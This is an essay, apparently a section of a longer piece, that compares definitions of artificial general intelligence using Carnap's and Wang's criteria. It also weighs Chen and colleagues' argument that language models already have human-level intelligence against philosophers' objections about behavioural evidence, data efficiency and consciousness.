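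The blog post *Turing cycles* concludes that AI has human-level intelligence in one sense but not in another, because the phrase covers several related abilities. That seems right, but people can still ask about each ability separately. The post adds that people often associate "AGI" with superintelligence and robots from films. People who expect a robot like C-3PO will be unimpressed by software that does office work such as filling in spreadsheets.

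### What makes one definition better than another

Two people can mean different things by "AI" without either being wrong, but one meaning may still be more useful. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), Rudolf Carnap discussed replacing a vague concept with a more exact one, which he called "explication". One of his examples is "fish", a word people once also used for whales because whales live in the sea. Zoologists adopted a narrower concept that excludes whales. It departed from ordinary usage, but it let them say much more about the animals it still covered.

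Computer science has a particularly successful explication of "general-purpose computer." In 1936 Turing defined a universal machine as one that can carry out any computation that any other machine of its type can, once it has a description of that machine, and this gives the term a fairly exact meaning. In Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compare language models to ENIAC, the 1945 machine that people now recognize as the first general-purpose electronic computer, even though later ones are far better. They expect people to look back on language models in the same way. But nobody has an equally exact account of general intelligence. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, commenting on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, doubts that Turing would have applied his idea of universality to intelligence.

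Pei Wang's *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019) uses Carnap's criteria, by which a good definition should be close to existing usage, draw a sharp boundary, be fruitful (lead to useful research or predictions) and be simple. Wang defines intelligence as the capacity of an information-processing system "to adapt to its environment while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". Such a system has limited memory and computing power, has to respond in time, and may meet a task nobody prepared it for. The clerk is in this position when three customers are waiting and one has brought in a bread maker.

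By this definition, a system that knows almost nothing can be intelligent, while a very skilful one that can't adapt is not. It also covers crows and babies, which the instruction definition excludes. But it concerns intelligence of any degree, so we can't use it to decide when a machine has reached the human kind.

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had already objected to making limited resources part of the definition. They argue that the condition is unnecessary if every real system has limited resources, and that if somebody invented a computer without such limits, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machine was intelligent. They add that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't call it more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. Wang can reply that a machine with unlimited resources could play perfect chess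 by checking every possible game, which takes no intelligence. The rat and chess examples both seem persuasive, which suggests that ordinary usage doesn't settle whether limited resources belong in the definition.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, replied to Wang in a 2020 collection of commentaries. He preferred McCarthy's later definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world. This definition is simple and close to how people use the word, but it doesn't separate intelligent systems from unintelligent ones, because even a thermostat achieves a goal.

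A sharp boundary for what counts as AI is hard to draw. Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that a claim about AGI has no definite meaning until somebody specifies the tasks, how often each kind comes up, how to score them and what resources the system may use. Suppose a machine sorts 95 per cent of familiar tickets correctly and 20 per cent of unfamiliar ones. It scores 87.5 per cent overall in a shop where nine tickets in ten are familiar, but 65 per cent where only six in ten are. If the pass mark is 80 per cent, the machine would count as AI in the first shop but not in the second.

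Majumdar also proves that arbitrarily small changes in the mix of tasks can reverse a verdict. This matters less if we judge by an average score, because changing 1 per cent of the tickets can move the average by at most one point. The verdict would change only for a machine already within a point of the pass mark.

### Scoring the three definitions

We can score each definition from 1 to 5 on Wang's criteria. These scores are rough judgments, and another person might reasonably change several of them.

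| Criterion | Task | Instruction | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to usage | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Sharp boundary | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Fruitful | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Simple | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| **Total** | **13** | **12** | **12** |

The task definition is closest to how people talk about AGI, while the knowledge definition excludes most people we consider intelligent. The instruction definition is the least precise, since a tester has to decide which jobs to include and what counts as ordinary teaching. But it is the most useful for predicting how a machine will do in a job it has never done, because a score on familiar tasks is weak evidence of that.

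A difference of one point means very little, and the ranking depends on how much weight each criterion gets. Lawyers drafting a contract care mainly about the boundary. If they count it three times, the task definition gets 19 points, the knowledge definition 18 and the instruction definition 16. If the owner of a shop where the work keeps changing counts fruitfulness three times instead, the instruction definition gets 20 points, the knowledge definition 18 and the task definition 17.

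A research council deciding whether to pay for scientists or computers would also disagree about the scores themselves. Because it wants to predict discoveries, it might give the knowledge definition 5 for fruitfulness and the instruction definition 2. If it counted fruitfulness three times, the knowledge definition would win with 24 points, against 17 for the tasks definition and 14 for the instruction definition. Which definition is best therefore depends on what someone wants to use it for.

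### A word that expresses approval

In *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), W. B. Gallie gave another reason why people keep arguing about some concepts. He imagined a sport in which the champions are the team that plays best, whatever the score. Some supporters admire speed and others admire control or spin, and each group insists that its own team are the true champions. They could agree about what happened on every throw and still disagree about who the champions are. Banning the word "champions" wouldn't end the argument, because they would still disagree about what is most admirable in the game. Gallie thought that "art" and "democracy" work in much the same way.

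"Intelligent" resembles these words. It is usually a compliment, and both sides of the debate take the human mind as their example but value different parts of it. The computer scientist Mikhail Belkin told Erika Johnson, who writes for the University of California, that the subject is emotionally charged because it challenges our standing as "uniquely intelligent". A sceptic could answer that AI companies have an equally strong motive for calling their own products intelligent. Neither motive is evidence of what the products can do.

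The comparison with Gallie's concepts is imperfect, since some people who say AGI has arrived mean it as a warning. But it suggests that better measurements won't completely end the dispute. The owner and her brother could agree that a machine's instruction gain is 45 points and still disagree about whether that deserves the same name as the clerk's mind.

### Moving the goalposts

In *Machines Who Think* (1979), Pamela McCorduck wrote that each time somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, critics said that it wasn't really thinking. People now call this pattern the AI effect. The computer scientist Larry Tesler said that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. If that were the definition, no evidence could ever show that AI had arrived.

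Some people raise their standard for intelligence because they have learned something about the task. Douglas Hofstadter predicted in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that a program able to beat anyone at chess would also have general intelligence. After Deep Blue's victory, he had to either call that program generally intelligent or give up his prediction. He was right to conclude that chess requires less intelligence than he had thought.

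Other critics objected to the Turing test long before a machine passed it. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation of limited length. It would pass the test by looking up each reply, and hardly anyone would call it intelligent. No such machine could exist, because a judge who types only 50 words from a vocabulary of 1,000 can produce 10^150 different sequences, and there are only about 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. Block used it to argue that passing the test isn't the same as being intelligent. Scientific American notes that GPT-4.5's success in the test in 2025 barely made the news, and treats this as an example of moving goalposts. But someone who had agreed with Block since 1981 had no reason to change their mind when GPT-4.5 passed.

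The same is true of learning from a teacher. In 1959 McCarthy wanted a program that could be told things, and Goertzel's robot student was in print years before language models became useful. So someone who won't count Astra as AI until people have taught it a range of jobs is using an old standard. The complaint is fairer against some newer demands. Scientific American mocks the expectation that AGI should solve PhD-level mathematics, write prizewinning fiction and make a fortune on the stock market, a combination hardly any human could manage.

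Quattrociocchi and colleagues make the opposite charge, that people who say AGI is here have lowered the standard. They point out that Legg and Hutter's 2007 definition required an agent to achieve goals in a broad range of environments, and that Goertzel stressed open-ended learning. More recent definitions replace this with scores on particular tests or a share of economically useful work. Their history is a little too simple, because Nilsson proposed his employment test in 2005, and Gubrud's 1997 definition was mainly about replacing people at work. People have moved the standard in both directions, which is easy to do because, as Majumdar complains, hardly anyone has said exactly what it is.

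A standard's age doesn't show whether it is good. The complaint about moving goalposts is strongest against a critic who accepted a test and then rejected it only because a machine passed.

### An argument that AGI is already here

The most careful version of the claim that AGI has arrived came seven months before Astra. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, start from an informal task definition, according to which a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a person can. They argue roughly as follows:

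1. Individual people have general intelligence, although none of them can do everything.
2. We know this from how they talk, behave and solve problems, without looking inside their heads.
3. The best language models now provide the same sort of evidence, and more of it than we ask of a person.
4. So, by the same standard, the models have general intelligence too.

When we conclude from behaviour that something is intelligent, we are making an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that would best account for what we observe. If the clerk can explain a warranty, calm an angry customer and find an error in the accounts, general intelligence explains this better than luck or a separate trick for each job.

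Chen and colleagues arrange the evidence in three tiers. The lowest, which they call the Turing-test level, includes basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier includes gold medals at academic olympiads, PhD-level problems in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. They think models have reached the first two tiers, and that requiring the third would be unfair because very few people reach it.

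They also reject several conditions that others place on general intelligence. In their view, a system doesn't have to be perfect or able to do every possible task, since no person is. It doesn't have to work like a human mind or exceed one. It doesn't need a body, because we would consider an alien intelligent even if we knew it only by radio. It doesn't need to set its own goals either, and they compare language models to an Oracle of Delphi that answers accurately but only when asked. They don't think models are disqualified by sometimes making false statements with confidence, since people have false memories too.

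This is a good answer to anyone who refuses to call a machine intelligent because it makes mistakes. It is less convincing where it moves from what a model can do to how the model came to do it.

### Whether the same behaviour is the same evidence

Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, objects on Daily Nous that we don't judge people by behaviour alone. We also know they have human brains, and we reasonably assume they produce their answers in roughly the way we do. He gives the example of an apple in a grocery store. A glance is normally enough to tell that it grew on a tree, but it wouldn't be if we knew that a lot of people had been making convincing imitations.

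A little arithmetic shows why this matters. Suppose we start by giving a machine a 10 per cent chance of having general intelligence, and that a machine with it would pass a certain exam 90 per cent of the time. If a machine without it could still pass 30 per cent of the time, because it had trained on similar exams, a pass raises our estimate to only 25 per cent:

```
odds after = odds before × P(pass if it has it) / P(pass if it lacks it)
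           = 1/9 × 0.9/0.3 = 1/3, or 25%
```

If nobody could prepare for a task, a machine without general intelligence might pass it only 3 per cent of the time. A pass would then raise the estimated probability that the machine has general intelligence to 77 per cent. All the figures are made up, but they show that Maudlin's point is a reason to choose better tests, such as teaching a machine an invented rule.

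Maudlin goes further, using a look-up table like Block's to show that good answers are never enough to establish intelligence. He also says language models prove that an unintelligent system can give such answers without being impossibly large. But this second claim assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the question at issue.

Edward Feser, a philosopher in the tradition of Thomas Aquinas, makes a similar objection to behavioural tests. In *Artificial Intelligence and Magical Thinking* (2019), he compares AI to stage magic. He argues that a machine doesn't come closer to thinking by imitating thought more convincingly, just as a conjuror doesn't come closer to real magic by hiding his tricks better. The comparison shows that a perfect imitation could still be an imitation, but Feser needs a separate argument about what thought is to show that language models are only imitating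 it. We also know roughly how conjurors do their tricks, and a trick usually fails if the audience can choose the props.

In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that we know how language models work. People built them to predict tokens, and this mechanism explains what they do, so there is no need to suppose that they are intelligent. By contrast, we don't have a full explanation of the human mind. To establish AGI, he says, we would need evidence of behaviour that the machine's known mechanism can't fully account for.

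No machine could meet that standard, because a machine's mechanism accounts for everything it does. If neuroscientists one day explained the brain completely, the same reasoning would give us no grounds for calling people intelligent, unless we exempted ourselves. Vannacci comes close to making that exemption, because he says that the concept of intelligence comes from the human case and that we need no other explanation there. Knowing how developers train a model is also different from knowing what its weights do. Leon Bergen, one of Chen's co-authors, told Erika Johnson that people have built highly capable systems without understanding why they succeeded.

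Quattrociocchi and colleagues have better evidence that similar answers can come from different processes. In one experiment they cite, people and language models judged the reliability of news sources under the same conditions. Their final verdicts often matched. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while models gave confident verdicts even when uncertainty was stated in the input. They also recall pigeons that learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including new photographs, though nobody concluded that the pigeons could reason flexibly.

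They conclude that similar behaviour by itself gives no insight into whether a system has the abilities that make up general intelligence. That is too strong, because they found the difference in their own experiment by observing behaviour. They just had to examine the models' confidence and criteria as well as their final answers. Their objection is therefore that Chen and colleagues rely on the wrong behaviour. It is also a factual claim about particular models, which researchers can test by repeating the experiment with newer ones.

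### What the reply about learning leaves out

Some critics object that Chen and colleagues leave out important conditions. On Daily Nous, Will Conner suggests that a generally intelligent system must be able to carry knowledge into new fields, form new goals when the situation changes, and pursue them. He argues that the alien on the radio might be intelligent without being generally intelligent. Daniel Story objects that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what people can do, but call it a bias in favour of humans when somebody mentions physical abilities. They could restrict the definition to thinking, but then they would have to say which human abilities count as thinking and why.

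The most important objection to the instruction definition is that children learn concepts from a few examples, while language models need enormous amounts of data. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good as one who took a single year. That is true of their chess, but if both took up a new game, we would expect the faster learner to have the advantage. Elisa Freschi, another philosopher writing on Daily Nous, thinks the difference in data is so great that a child must be recognizing patterns in a way that a language model doesn't. This doesn't follow from the amount of data alone, since a child also starts with a brain that evolution has shaped.

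Much of this part of the dispute would disappear if both sides stopped using the phrase "general intelligence". Both agree that models need far more text than a child hears, and that they can do a great deal once trained on it. Chen and colleagues defend a definition based on tasks, and their evidence is mostly performance on tasks. A gold medal in mathematics shows that a model can solve hard problems, but it doesn't show whether the model could take over the repair counter after twenty minutes with the owner. Their oracle raises the same doubt. However much it knew about washing machines, someone would have to tell it about a rule the owner made up that morning before we could find out whether it understood.

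### Intelligence without consciousness

Even if Chen and colleagues are right about intelligence, that doesn't settle whether language models are conscious. A baby can feel pain long before anyone can teach it a trade, and a machine might learn every job in the shop without feeling anything.

One of Leiter's readers thinks people care about human-like intelligence partly because they have to decide whether machines deserve moral consideration. If so, the tests in this debate are mostly the wrong ones, because whether we can wrong a machine probably depends more on whether it can feel than on how well it sorts tickets. The same reader points out that developers have trained models to say they aren't conscious, so the models' denials aren't evidence either way.
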